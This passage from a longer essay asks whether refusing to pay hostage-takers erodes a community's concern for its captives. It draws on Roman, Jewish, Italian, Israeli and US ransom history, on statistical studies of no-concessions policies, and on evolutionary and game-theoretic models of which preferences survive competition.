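In 216 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in southern Italy. He took thousands of prisoners and let them send messengers to Rome to ask for ransom. According to Appian's *Hannibalic War*, relatives gathered around the senate house and begged the Senate to let them pay with their own money. The Senate refused. *Periochae 21-25*, an ancient summary of Livy's history, records that Rome was so short of men that it armed 8,000 slaves. *Livy's History of Rome* adds that the slaves cost more than ransoming the prisoners would have.

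According to the Greek historian Polybius, who wrote within a century of the battle, the Senate turned down the ransom mostly because of soldiers whom Hannibal had not yet captured. Hannibal wanted money, but he also wanted Roman soldiers to learn that they could survive a defeat, because they would then fight less hard. So the Senate refused to pay and required its troops by law to win or die. Livy mentions money as well, saying that the senators didn't want to empty the treasury or fill Hannibal's.

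The Romans do not seem to have stopped caring about the prisoners. Livy says that most senators had relatives among them, and that a weeping crowd walked the messengers to the city gate. In 194 BC, more than twenty years later, the Roman commander Flamininus asked Greek cities to find and free the Romans whom Hannibal had sold there as slaves, and the Achaeans bought the freedom of about 1,200. By then the men had spent two decades in slavery, no enemy could profit from their release, and it cost Rome almost nothing. His request is a bit like paying for the beetle treatment, because it shows what Romans wanted for these men when nobody was using them as leverage.

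Rome also came to treat surviving a lost battle as a disgrace, even for soldiers who were never captured. It sent those who had escaped from Cannae to serve in Sicily until the war ended. Livy writes in *The History of Rome* that the Senate later imposed the same penalty on survivors of another defeat and barred both groups from spending the winter in any town.

This harshness may well have come before the refusal rather than resulted from it, since Livy says Rome had shown its captured soldiers little indulgence since early times. Polybius also tells the story as an example of Roman resolve, so he had little reason to dwell on anyone who thought the Senate was wrong.

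### A cap on ransoms in Jewish law

Few traditions rank the rescue of captives as high as Judaism does. The Jerusalem Post cites Maimonides, the medieval philosopher and jurist, who listed seven biblical commands fulfilled by freeing a captive. It also cites Joseph Kolon, a fifteenth-century rabbi who compared anyone who needlessly delays a rescue to a murderer. Leaders may pay a ransom with money collected to build a synagogue, and some authorities let them sell Torah scrolls to raise the money.

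Yet the Mishnah, a code of Jewish law from about AD 200, forbids a community to redeem captives for more than their value, for the sake of *tikkun olam*, which here means roughly the good of society. Sefaria's *פדיון שבויים* ("redemption of captives") quotes a Talmudic discussion of whether the rule protects the community from ruin or discourages captors from taking more people. Following the medieval commentator Rashi, Ohr Somayach's *Gittin 44* explains that a rich relative may pay whatever he likes if the rule only protects public funds, but not if it is meant to discourage kidnappers, because his money would tempt them as much as anyone's.

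The Talmud doesn't settle the question. It reports that Levi bar Darga paid 13,000 gold dinars for his daughter, but the sage Abaye replies that the rabbis may not have approved. A later legal code, in Sefaria's *The Mitzvah of Pidyon Sh'vuyim*, adopts the second reason but allows people to ransom themselves at any price and a community to pay more for a scholar or a student who might become one.

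A cap is not a refusal, because the community still pays up to the limit. What the captor loses is the extra profit that comes from the community's love. If "value" means what the captive would fetch in a slave market, a kidnapper can get that much and no more, however badly the family wants the captive back. In the forest model, the owner would be offering the timber price of 20 for each forest and never going higher. The rival's income would no longer depend on how much the owner cares, so the owner would gain nothing by caring less. (A rival whose threats cost 10 could still make a profit, though.)

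The best-known test of the cap on ransoms involved Meir of Rothenburg, a leading rabbi whom the German king imprisoned in the 1280s. In a passage reproduced in Sefaria's *How Much Should We Pay to Redeem Captives*, the sixteenth-century rabbi Solomon Luria says he had heard that the king demanded a large sum, and that the Jewish communities wanted to pay it but Meir wouldn't let them because of the cap. Meir died in captivity in 1293, and fourteen years later a wealthy admirer paid for the return of his body.

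Luria was repeating hearsay nearly three centuries old, so the details may be wrong. If he heard correctly, the hostage himself refused to be ransomed, and his refusal was stricter than the later code, which allows a higher price for scholars. The communities that obeyed him had been ready to pay, which is some sign that they found the cap hard to accept and no sign that they were indifferent.

### Italy and the families' money

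Criminal gangs in Italy carried out 487 ransom kidnappings between 1970 and 1982, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND. The government's responses included outlawing ransom payments, freezing bank accounts in some cases and banning insurance against kidnapping. A 1991 law required courts to freeze the assets of victims' close relatives.

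Such a freeze makes sense only if families would otherwise pay. Like Schelling's lorry driver who can't open the lock, they can't comply with the demand. They love the victim as much as before, but the state has blocked their access to the money for the ransom.

Some families got around the rules by negotiating in secret, which the authorities had hoped to discourage, and those that cooperated could still arrange a ransom. Jenkins sees little apparent effect from the payment bans in Italy and Colombia, and adds that many people would find it morally repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative. Some measures were aimed at rich Italians who had staged their own kidnappings to evade taxes and currency controls, rather than at gangs.

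It is harder to say what the freeze implies about the state. Legislators who stop a family from paying put people whom gangs might kidnap later ahead of the current hostage. They could still value all of them equally if they believed the freeze would prevent enough kidnappings.

### Israel's two policies

Israel has made extraordinary concessions to recover captives. In 2011 it released more than 1,000 Palestinian prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas had held for five years. The Truth International's *Hannibal Directive* says this is the most prisoners Israel has released for any soldier.

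The same army had a rule, drawn up in the 1980s, that put soldiers' lives at risk to prevent their capture. The Hannibal Directive let troops fire at enemies who were abducting a comrade even if they might kill him, as AFP's *Israel revokes policy on preventing capture of soldiers at all costs* described it in 2016. The Independent describes it more broadly, as an order to prevent the kidnapping of soldiers by whatever means necessary, even at the expense of civilian hostages' lives. (Some sources trace the name to the Carthaginian Hannibal, who poisoned himself to avoid capture by the Romans, but Israeli officials say a computer chose it at random.)

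Amnesty International accused Israel of using the Hannibal Directive after a soldier was captured in Rafah in 2014, and said there was strong evidence of war crimes. Israel denied this. The chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, cancelled the directive in 2016 and said the army would write new orders for different situations, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF officers invoked defunct 'Hannibal Protocol' during Oct. 7 fighting*.

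Seven years later, during the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, officers invoked the directive again at three military facilities, Haaretz reported, based on testimony from officers and soldiers. According to Common Dreams, a United Nations inquiry concluded that the army "had likely applied" the directive that day.

The worst disputed case happened at Kibbutz Be'eri, where an Israeli tank fired two shells towards a house in which Hamas was holding 14 hostages. Thirteen of them died in the fighting. The Times of Israel reported at the time that it was unclear how many the tank fire had harmed. The army's inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the shells hurt nobody inside the house, but that shrapnel hit two civilians outside. Whether the commander was following the directive is also disputed.

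The directive and the exchanges probably have the same cause. A captured soldier is great leverage for an enemy because Israel will give up so much to get him back, and a commander who knows this has a strong reason to stop the capture. This would be like the forest's owner shooting at the arsonists, knowing that the shots could start a fire.

If the broader reports about October 7 are right, a procedure meant to stop the capture of soldiers also endangered civilians, even though the army had already cancelled it. That resembles the spread in step 6 of the erosion argument, where a defence outlasts its purpose and affects other hostages. But here a way of acting spread, and the officers who used it in the chaos of a surprise attack may have valued the hostages as much as anyone did. Israel also later resumed its exchanges. In October 2025 it freed nearly 2,000 Palestinians in a deal that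 returned the last twenty living hostages.

### Does refusing to pay prevent kidnappings?

A community that refuses hostage-takers' demands is usually accepting more risk to its current captives so that fewer people will be taken later. Researchers disagree about whether refusing reduces later hostage-taking.

Most of the modern evidence is about the United States and Britain, which say they make no concessions to terrorists. The American policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. When a reporter asked about the kidnappers' demands, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for RAND in 1972, says that Nixon's answer became the general policy without any review of the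 alternatives.

The main evidence in its favour comes from Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler's *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), which Jenkins describes in detail. They used records of politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. (Many of the ten are also in the European Union, so those two groups overlap.) As the figures show, the groups differ less than their reputations:

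| Nationality of the hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Captors gained something in about one in ten cases even when the hostages came from countries with the strictest policies against concessions. Sometimes another government made the concession. In the 1980s, the United States secretly broke its own rule by selling arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon.

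Brandt, George and Sandler estimated how much kidnappers' past successes raised the rate of kidnapping. They used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and can be used to find dates when that rate changed. For 2001–2013, they estimated that successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978, the range was 26% to 57%. Under the 2001–2013 estimates, a country that would otherwise have ten kidnappings a year could expect about six to nine more.

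Sandler says in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release (Horner, 2016), that each hostage freed by giving in leads to roughly one more kidnapping. He doesn't claim that refusing keeps anyone safe. The United States still had the most victims of any country, but he thinks it would have had many more if it had paid.

Jenkins drew on case histories and simple counts, and found little evidence that refusing deters kidnappers. In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues at RAND had compared governments that followed different policies:

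- Brazil gave in. It released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.
- Uruguay refused, and the kidnappings continued anyway.
- Argentina's government refused too, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

In all three countries the kidnappings stopped after the government crushed the groups responsible, often by torture and other brutal methods. Jenkins thinks the likelihood of capture and punishment matters more than any policy on ransoms. He points out that American families routinely pay criminal kidnappers, yet the crime is rare in the United States because the police catch nearly everyone who tries it.

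One large database records 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans taken by terrorists and other kidnappers between 1970 and 2016. The United States and Britain, which most clearly refuse to pay ransoms, had the most victims. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study by the Washington think tank New America, covered 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the US Military Academy at West Point also found little sign that jihadist groups select victims by nationality.

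### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions. Jenkins asks whether kidnappings of Americans fell after the United States adopted its policy, and they did not fall noticeably. Brandt, George and Sandler ask whether there would have been more kidnappings under a different policy, which cannot be observed directly.

Raw counts can also mislead, because some countries have far more people in danger than others. Suppose a country that refuses to pay ransoms has 3,000 citizens working in a dangerous region, and kidnappers take 30 of them. Another country, which pays, has 1,000 citizens there, and kidnappers take 15. The first country has twice as many hostages, but its citizens face a lower risk of being kidnapped, 1% rather than 1.5%. The totals above don't adjust for this.

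The statistical model may make concessions look more harmful than they were, because a powerful kidnapping group may both take more hostages and win more concessions. Geography could have a similar effect. Jenkins notes that some of al-Qaeda's kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. He calls the findings robust but wants a closer look at such circumstances.

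The researchers also counted different things. The press release gives 84 American victims from 2001 to 2013, while New America counts 225 up to 2016. Loertscher and Milton include people taken by pirates, and two incidents involving 77 Turks put Turkey at the top of their list. Even a correctly recorded case can be credited to the wrong policy. When guerrillas in Uruguay released the British ambassador in 1971, people called it a victory for refusing to pay, but in 2002 a newspaper reported that someone had secretly paid them £42,000.

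Jenkins partly agrees with his opponents. He considers the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, and one of his examples is the growing number of prisoners Brazil released in exchange for hostages. Paying can encourage kidnapping even if refusing doesn't prevent it, because kidnappers have other reasons to take hostages. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill someone and blame an obstinate government. Others never learn the policy of the victim's government or don't believe it, and criminal gangs don't care whether a government or a family pays.

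In the forest model, the rival wants only money and knows exactly whom it is threatening. Refusing to pay should work best against kidnappers like that, and Brandt, George and Sandler's result may come mainly from cases involving them. If the kidnappers want an execution video, a community that writes off its hostages loses them and gains nothing.

### How the hostages fared

Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*. The gap was widest for ISIS. New America also found that 14 of the 15 Americans taken by ISIS or its close allies died, while 14 of ISIS's 16 hostages from continental Europe went free.

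Refusing to pay is only one possible cause. Jihadist groups were especially hostile to the United States, which was fighting them, and they could gain more from killing an American for propaganda than from keeping one alive to bargain with. But Loertscher and Milton observe that these groups regard France similarly and still release French citizens much more often.

The difference shrinks, and partly reverses, in figures that cover all kinds of captors. Security Praxis, a blog, sets out the share of hostages who died in captivity, by execution or during a rescue, using two databases:

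| Nationality | New America | Loertscher and Milton |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 23% |
| French | 11% | 17% |
| British | 10% | 13% |
| Italian | not given | 5% |

British hostages were slightly less likely to die than French ones, although Britain says it refuses to pay ransoms and France has reportedly paid them. Failed rescues could explain part of this. So could France's attempt to move towards refusing in 2010, which New America says led to more French hostages dying. Jenkins notes that captors outside the jihadist groups killed only 6% of their British hostages, and he suggests that private ransoms saved some of the rest.

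Hostages whose governments refuse to pay often seem to face a greater risk of death, at least when their captors are jihadists, but the data can't separate the effect of the policy from the other things that make a nationality a target.

### What the refusers went on doing

American officials have rarely treated hostages as already lost. In 1970, when Uruguayan guerrillas held the American adviser Dan Mitrione, the United States pressed Uruguay to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. After 1973, it let other governments make concessions for American captives and didn't stop families from paying. The FBI reportedly threatened James Foley's relatives with prosecution if they paid a ransom to ISIS, which later killed him. But in 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families for paying. He also set up a team to coordinate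 hostage recovery and created posts for a special envoy and a family coordinator.

Some of this may be politics, since a hostage's death can badly damage a president whether or not he cares about the victim. Even so, this treatment seems hard to explain if the hostages had been written off.

Attitudes to ransom did change, though, which is perhaps the best evidence in these histories that concern for hostages eroded. In the eighteenth century, churches in American ports collected "redemption money" to free sailors from North African pirates. Jenkins writes that Americans once saw paying a ransom as noble, even as a religious duty, but have come to see it as dishonourable and weak. In the early 1970s, Secretary of State William Rogers told colleagues that the country needed a "masculine policy" on terrorists. People who first refuse to pay for strategic reasons can come to despise paying,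 and might then refuse even when it would bring a hostage home without harming anyone else.

The churchgoers would then have lost something they valued, but that would be a narrower loss than becoming indifferent to the sailors. The change also took two centuries, and the no-concessions policy existed for only the last few decades of that period.

People today don't seem to hold a fixed view on whether to make concessions to hostage-takers. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) examines how people judge such policies. *Blow hot and cold*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports three studies with 1,547 participants and argues that support for concessions can change substantially with what people learn about the consequences. If opinion responds to the consequences for hostages and future victims, much of the support for refusing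 concessions probably rests on beliefs about what works, which people could hold without caring any less about the hostages.

We should be careful about generalising from these cases. Historians recorded Rome's decision because it was agonising, and Luria passed on a story about a rabbi's sacrifice. A community that had stopped caring would have no senate debate or weeping crowd to describe, so famous refusals are likely to come from people who still cared. The Hannibal Directive may be in the record for the opposite reason, because it was an unusually harsh rule that attracted investigators. Nobody measured concern for captives before and after any of these rules came in, so a slow decline, like the numbing that psychologists look for in individuals, could easily have gone unnoticed.

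These cases show that a community can refuse to pay for its captives and still value them, but we can't tell from them how often refusing leads a community to stop valuing its captives. They are better evidence of a change in what communities demand of their own members. Roman soldiers had to win or die, Italian families lost access to their savings, and Israeli soldiers had to accept that their own side might fire on them. Those demands could weaken other things the community values, such as trust between soldiers and their commanders, without making it care less about the captives.

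## Does competition select for having nothing to lose?

A community can care about its captives for centuries and still come to matter less if communities with fewer attachments grow faster. In this version of the erosion argument, nobody has to choose indifference or gradually become indifferent.

A population of owners can come to care less about forests without any owner's values changing, if those who love forests grow more slowly than the rest and end up with a smaller share of the total. An owner whose values are perfectly secure can therefore still lose ground. This process is different from an owner training itself out of loving a forest, but the two can mix, since an owner who is falling behind may copy one who is getting ahead.

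### Losing ground without changing

Suppose caring owners hold 90% of all resources. Detached owners, who have no attachments a rival could use against them, hold the other 10%. Everyone would grow by 5% a period if left alone, but paying extortionists cuts the caring owners' growth to 3%. After *t* periods, the ratio of detached to caring holdings is

$$\frac{10}{90}\left(\frac{1.05}{1.03}\right)^{t}$$

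The two groups are level when this equals 1, after about 114 periods. After roughly another 114, the caring owners are down to 10%.

When the groups draw level, the caring owners have about 29 times what they started with, and they love their forests as much as ever. But they have lost influence over anything that depends on relative size, such as who gets the next piece of unclaimed land. An owner who only wants to look after its own forests may not mind, at least until a rival grows large enough to make bigger threats.

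The example assumes that the payments leave the contest, perhaps to criminals who spend the money at once. If the detached owners are the extortionists, they collect 1.80 in the first period on top of 0.50 from ordinary growth, so their holdings of 10 grow by 23%. The groups are then level after about 31 periods. Smaller losses to extortion only delay the result:

| Growth of caring owners after paying | Periods until level, if payments leave the contest | Periods until level, if the detached collect them |
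|---|---|---|
| 3% | 114 | 31 |
| 4% | 230 | 61 |
| 4.5% | 460 | 123 |
| 5% | Never | Never |

These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic would work for any steady disadvantage. It doesn't show whether caring is a disadvantage, or whether the gap would last a hundred periods while the losing side looked for better defences.

### Rivals that want only to grow

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith says he expects advanced AI to outdo people at almost every kind of work, but he doesn't think this settles whether human values can compete. AI systems might do the work while people supply the values, as when parents hire a security guard. Supposing they do, he asks whether some values would still be a handicap.

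He separates this from a more familiar worry about wasteful races. If several groups rush to colonise space and burn most of what they find to get there first, all of them would prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make and keep an agreement. Even an AI system whose only goal was making paperclips would agree, because it needs the material.

A "locust-like" rival is a growth maximizer that wants to burn through resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy let it reach the next one 1% faster, it would burn the galaxy. Owners who wanted to live there wouldn't, and neither would the paperclip maker. The locust-like rival has no reason to sign a treaty against burning galaxies, because it wants to burn them. Likewise, a rival that likes building weapons has no reason to agree to limit an arms race. Coordination works when everyone wants to avoid the waste, which isn't true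 in either case.

The rival in this example wins through speed, not extortion, and would outgrow caring owners even if it never threatened anybody. Carlsmith comes closest to extortion in a list of other possible handicaps, where he says that good values may have "unique vulnerabilities", such as a need to protect frail biological humans, who would be hostages in the sense used here. He also lists a refusal to lie or steal, a reluctance to use methods that cause suffering, the resources needed to keep one's values from drifting, and time spent on reflection. The talk therefore supports the general claim that values can slow an owner down more than it supports the claim that they do so through extortion.

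Carlsmith thinks the pressure could be gradual. People who first want money for the sake of their forests may come to want it for its own sake, and this may give them an advantage over people who don't. If so, growth maximizers could become more common in a population without anyone setting out to build them.

He has doubts about the argument, though. When an audience member asked whether either side might have the handicaps, he admitted that his approach was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. An owner with bad values might also have promises it won't break or weak creatures it wants to protect. It would be surprising if no conceivable rival had an advantage over good values, but real competition may never produce such a rival. He also doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to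 it on land.

Another questioner suggested that competition often rewards goodness, because firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to what they can pay. In the growth example, a market would serve the caring owners well at first, when they hold 90% of the resources, and less well as their share falls.

One commenter on the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it about 80% likely that defending territory in space will be easier than taking it. On that view, leaving locust-like rivals unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The 80% figure is one person's guess, and Carlsmith said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

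If the reader is right, a detached owner's growth slows once others have claimed the available territory, and a rival would struggle to reach a well-defended forest. But good defences would not help Bob, who cares about the mistreatment of animals wherever it happens. Alice can mistreat them on her own land, and good defences would make it safer for her to do so.

The same reader raised two further problems. Groups that stop to reflect could lose a race to launch the first space probes. And without policing everywhere, someone with very few resources might be able to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. A person who could do that and didn't mind dying would be a formidable extortionist.

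### Animals with nothing to lose

To study why an animal with poor prospects might be dangerous, biologists often begin with the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest something worth *V* offspring to the winner. A hawk fights and a dove retreats. Two hawks each win half the time, and the loser has *C* fewer offspring, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) examined a rule they called Bourgeois, under which an animal fights on its own territory and retreats on anyone else's. If *V* is less than *C*, an intruder that fights does worse on average than one that retreats, so the rule is stable and owners keep their territories without a fight.

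Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that *C* depends on what the intruder can expect if it retreats. Suppose a territory is worth ten offspring, and an intruder that fights has a 10% chance of winning and otherwise dies, so fighting gives it one expected offspring. It should retreat if vacant territories are common enough that it can expect three offspring by doing so, but if they are so rare that it can expect only 0.2, it should fight, even though it will probably be killed.

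Grafen called this the desperado effect. It occurs only when territories last, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. Speckled wood butterflies, which occupy patches of sunlight on a woodland floor, meet none of these conditions. The patches disappear within hours and new ones keep forming, so a butterfly without a patch now may well have one soon.

The effect also requires a rule that makes the same individuals lose every time, which Grafen called a divisive asymmetry. A rule that favors bigger animals is divisive if adult size is fixed. A rule that favors older animals isn't, because young animals have a reason to stay alive until they are old enough to win. A rule that favors younger animals is divisive because an old animal will lose for the rest of its life.

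Grafen's argument is about how an animal should behave once it has nothing to lose, and it doesn't show that selection favors being in that position. The desperate intruder in his example expects one offspring, while the territory holder may have ten. Grafen adds that the holder has the same reason to fight as the intruder, because losing the territory would leave it with almost no chance of breeding. Although desperation makes an opponent dangerous, he expects territories to end up with bigger animals that fight better, not with the most desperate ones.

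We may learn more from his argument about people who keep paying. If owners who care lose every bargain with extortionists, the arrangement is divisive. An owner about to lose their last forest has strong reason to fight instead of paying again. Extortionists who want a steady income should therefore leave their victims something to protect.

The evidence from animals is less clear than the theory. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) reviewed experiments on contests over ownership and found them inconclusive, because the experiments often couldn't separate how motivated the animals were to fight from how the contests turned out.

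### The rabbit and the fox

A second idea from biology suggests that having more at stake can be an advantage. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) proposed the life–dinner principle, based on the fact that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses dinner. Selection is therefore stronger on rabbits, and a lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve one under weaker selection. Rabbits' ability to escape should then improve faster than foxes' ability to catch them. By analogy, an owner that stands to lose its forest should put more into defence than a rival puts into attacks that bring in a little extra money.

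Biologists repeated the principle for decades without much formal testing. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) modeled it in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that it can easily be reversed by another asymmetry, which is that prey usually outnumber predators. An individual rabbit therefore seldom meets a fox, while every fox has to hunt. Dawkins had named this the rare-enemy principle.

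In their first model, each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time and a proportion *p* succeed. There are *N<sub>y</sub>* predators and *N<sub>x</sub>* prey, which die of other causes at rates *μ<sub>y</sub>* and *μ<sub>x</sub>*. The number *b* measures how readily failed hunts lead to a predator's death. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

$$b < (ap)^2 \cdot \frac{N_y}{N_x} \cdot \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

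With one attack per unit of time, a success rate of one half and equal death rates from other causes, *b* must be below 0.25 if predators and prey are equally numerous, and below 0.025 if there are ten prey for each predator. McLean and colleagues' second model lets running speeds evolve in both predators and prey.

When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators could come to catch nearly everything they chased. The opposite extreme, in which almost every hunt failed, never occurred. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds only when all else is equal.

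If extortion works similarly, rare extortionists who depend on it for a living may improve faster than their many victims. But their rarity would also weaken any pressure on the victims to stop caring, because an owner that receives one threat in a lifetime loses little by caring about its forest.

The comparison between predation and extortion is limited because an extortionist gets paid only if the target minds the loss, while a fox can eat a rabbit whether or not the rabbit minds. The life–dinner principle therefore explains how hard a target defends itself, but not whether the target would do better to stop minding. A model by the economists Eswaran and Neary is more relevant to that question. In it, natural selection gives someone who has put work into an object a stronger preference for it than an interloper has, so selection can strengthen an attachment to something that others want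 to take.

### When costly preferences survive

In 1992, Güth and Yaari pioneered a more general economic theory of which preferences survive competition. People in these models act on what they want, but selection depends only on their material payoffs, such as money or offspring. Someone who wants something besides material payoff needn't do worse if other people know this and treat them differently because of it.

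DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe a simple game that shows how this works. Two players each choose a level of effort, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the first player's material payoff is

$$a_1(\kappa a_2 + m - a_1)$$

The second player's payoff has the same form. If *κ* is positive, each player's effort helps the other, and if it is negative, each player's effort hurts the other. Players may also give some weight to the other's payoff. A positive weight makes them altruistic and a negative one makes them spiteful. Both know the weights and respond accordingly. Possajennikov (2000) found that the only stable weight is *κ*/(2 − *κ*), which is 1/3 when *κ* is 0.5 and −1/3 when *κ* is −1. With *m* at 12, the material payoffs are:

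| Effect of effort on the other player | Two selfish players | A player with the stable weight meets a selfish one | Two players with the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (*κ* = 0.5) | 64 each | Altruist 64.3, selfish player 66.9 | 67.5 each |
| Hurts (*κ* = −1) | 16 each | Spiteful player 17.3, selfish player 13.0 | 13.5 each |

When each player's effort helps the other, an altruist does better than a selfish player would, both against a selfish opponent (64.3 versus 64) and against an altruist (67.5 versus 66.9). Altruism therefore spreads, and everyone gains. When effort hurts the other player, spite spreads for the same reason, and everyone ends up with 13.5 instead of 16. The players in both games are equally rational and differ only in how their actions affect each other.

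Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, showed that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure from material self-interest, some amount of departure leaves a player materially better off. They reason that someone already doing the best they can loses very little directly by moving slightly away from it, while the effect on the other player's behavior is much larger in comparison.

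In the game above, for example, an altruist who gives a selfish partner's payoff a weight of 0.1 loses about 0.046 by working harder than a selfish player would, but gains about 0.22 because the partner works harder too. If the weight is only 0.01, the loss shrinks a hundredfold, to about 0.0005, while the gain shrinks only tenfold, to about 0.02.

Their result does not establish which departures will win. In a game where a little altruism helps, a little spite usually hurts, and vice versa. They cite earlier work in which altruism, spite, overconfidence, fairness and reciprocity could all survive. They also note that success can mean taking part in a larger share of economic activity, not only having more descendants. This definition suits owners who accumulate resources and may never have heirs.

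### Vengeance and loyalty

Extortion gives indifference an advantage, but other preferences could give the same advantage. In the forest model, a rival earns 40 from each threat. Suppose an owner still values every forest at 100 but is vengeful, and spends 25 to do 60 of damage to anyone who threatens it. A purely self-interested owner wouldn't retaliate, because revenge doesn't recover the payment. But a rival that knows the owner is vengeful expects to lose 20 on each threat, so it makes none. The owner never has to spend the 25, and it continues to treat the beetles.

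If the rival doesn't know that the owner will take revenge, it makes the threat anyway. The owner then pays 50 and spends another 25 on revenge, which leaves it worse off than a mild owner who just pays. Heifetz and colleagues mention Robert Frank's similar argument that emotions can be useful commitments, as when anger helps people who are known to be angry.

Loyalty can survive in a similar way. An owner known to stand by its partners even when it would gain by deserting them may attract partners more easily, as the altruists in the game got more effort from theirs. Competition that involves a lot of joint work could therefore reward the sort of attachment that extortion penalises. Vengefulness, though, is dangerous, since two vengeful owners who misunderstand each other may burn many forests. So selection against paying extortionists needn't produce owners who are detached or pleasant.

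### What a rival can see

These results depend on people knowing something about each other's preferences. Preferences that others can't observe can't influence how others behave, so their only remaining effect is to lower the holder's own material payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite two 2001 papers, by Ely and Yilankaya and by Ok and Vega-Redondo, which found that preferences can lead people away from materially self-interested play only if others have information about them.

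Hiding preferences would favor owners who care about forests only for their timber. Suppose the timber is worth 20 and a rival threatens a 50% risk of fire. An owner who cares only about money would pay at most 10 to remove that risk, while an owner who loves the forest would pay 50. If the rival can't tell them apart, it demands 50 from both. The owner who loves the forest pays 50, while the other refuses and loses 10 on average, a difference of 40.

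But what costs the loving owner money is paying. If it refuses, it loses the same 10 in expected timber as the detached owner. It suffers much more by its own valuation, but suffering doesn't slow its growth. Selection on resources can therefore favor refusal without distinguishing a detached owner from one who refuses and grieves. (The loving owner will still spend more on beetles and fire crews, and so grow more slowly. That is Christiano's point about people wanting things besides influence, and it would be true in a world with no extortion.)

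Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that when preferences are perfectly visible and every possible preference can compete, a stable population must be efficient, meaning that its members miss no gains they could have made together. Otherwise, newcomers can treat the existing population as everyone else does while cooperating with each other, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call a "secret handshake". In the spite example, newcomers who recognised each other and took full account of each other's payoffs would get 18 each, against 13.5 for the spiteful majority, so they could spread even while rare.

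That would be encouraging for caring owners who recognise one another, if the result holds up outside the model. DiGiovanni and colleagues doubt that it always does, because a strategy that treats insiders and outsiders differently is more complicated and so harder to learn and use. They also point out that the earlier models left out players who commit to a fixed action regardless of whom they face. When they include such players and penalise complexity, the simple fixed action that suits material self-interest wins in a single game. In their numerical experiments, altruism or spite can return if players face many different games and each special rule is penalised, because one general preference is penalised less than a separate rule for each game.

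Real owners' preferences would mostly be partly visible. Heifetz and colleagues worked through an example in which players see each other's preferences only some of the time, see them with errors, or can spend resources to signal them. Departures from self-interest survived in all three versions for almost all values of the model's parameters. Dekel and colleagues had shown that even rare glimpses of the other side's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome if they reveal those preferences fully. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, found that the quality of the information can matter more than how often people get it. Strict equilibria (those in which anyone who deviates alone does worse) remain stable however frequent the glimpses are, if each reveals almost nothing. An extortionist might therefore learn more from one leaked set of private accounts than from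 years of public statements.

People also have reasons to fake how much they care. A detached owner may want to seem loyal when dealing with partners, and a loving owner may want to seem detached when dealing with rivals. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they assume that players know each other's preferences. They argue that people who meet repeatedly can learn these preferences, but that is less likely to help against an extortionist who appears once.

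### What the selection claim needs

Extortion has to succeed often to make caring owners lose ground. If only one caring owner in ten pays in any given period, the average loss falls from 2 percentage points of growth to 0.2, and the growth maximizers take about 1,150 periods to catch up, assuming the payments don't add to any competitor's growth. Over that long, almost any other difference between owners could matter more. The extortion also has to fall mainly on those who care, because a rival that burns factories would slow the growth maximizers too.

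Indifference prevents threats as well as payments only if rivals can see who is detached. If they can't, and the detached refuse every demand and lose a fifth as much as the caring owners pay, as in the timber example, the detached grow at 4.6% and the groups take about 143 periods to draw level instead of 114. Hidden preferences therefore slow the process but don't stop it. Visible preferences give indifference its full advantage, but vengeance and loyalty could also spread when they are visible, so visibility alone doesn't determine which of the three will.

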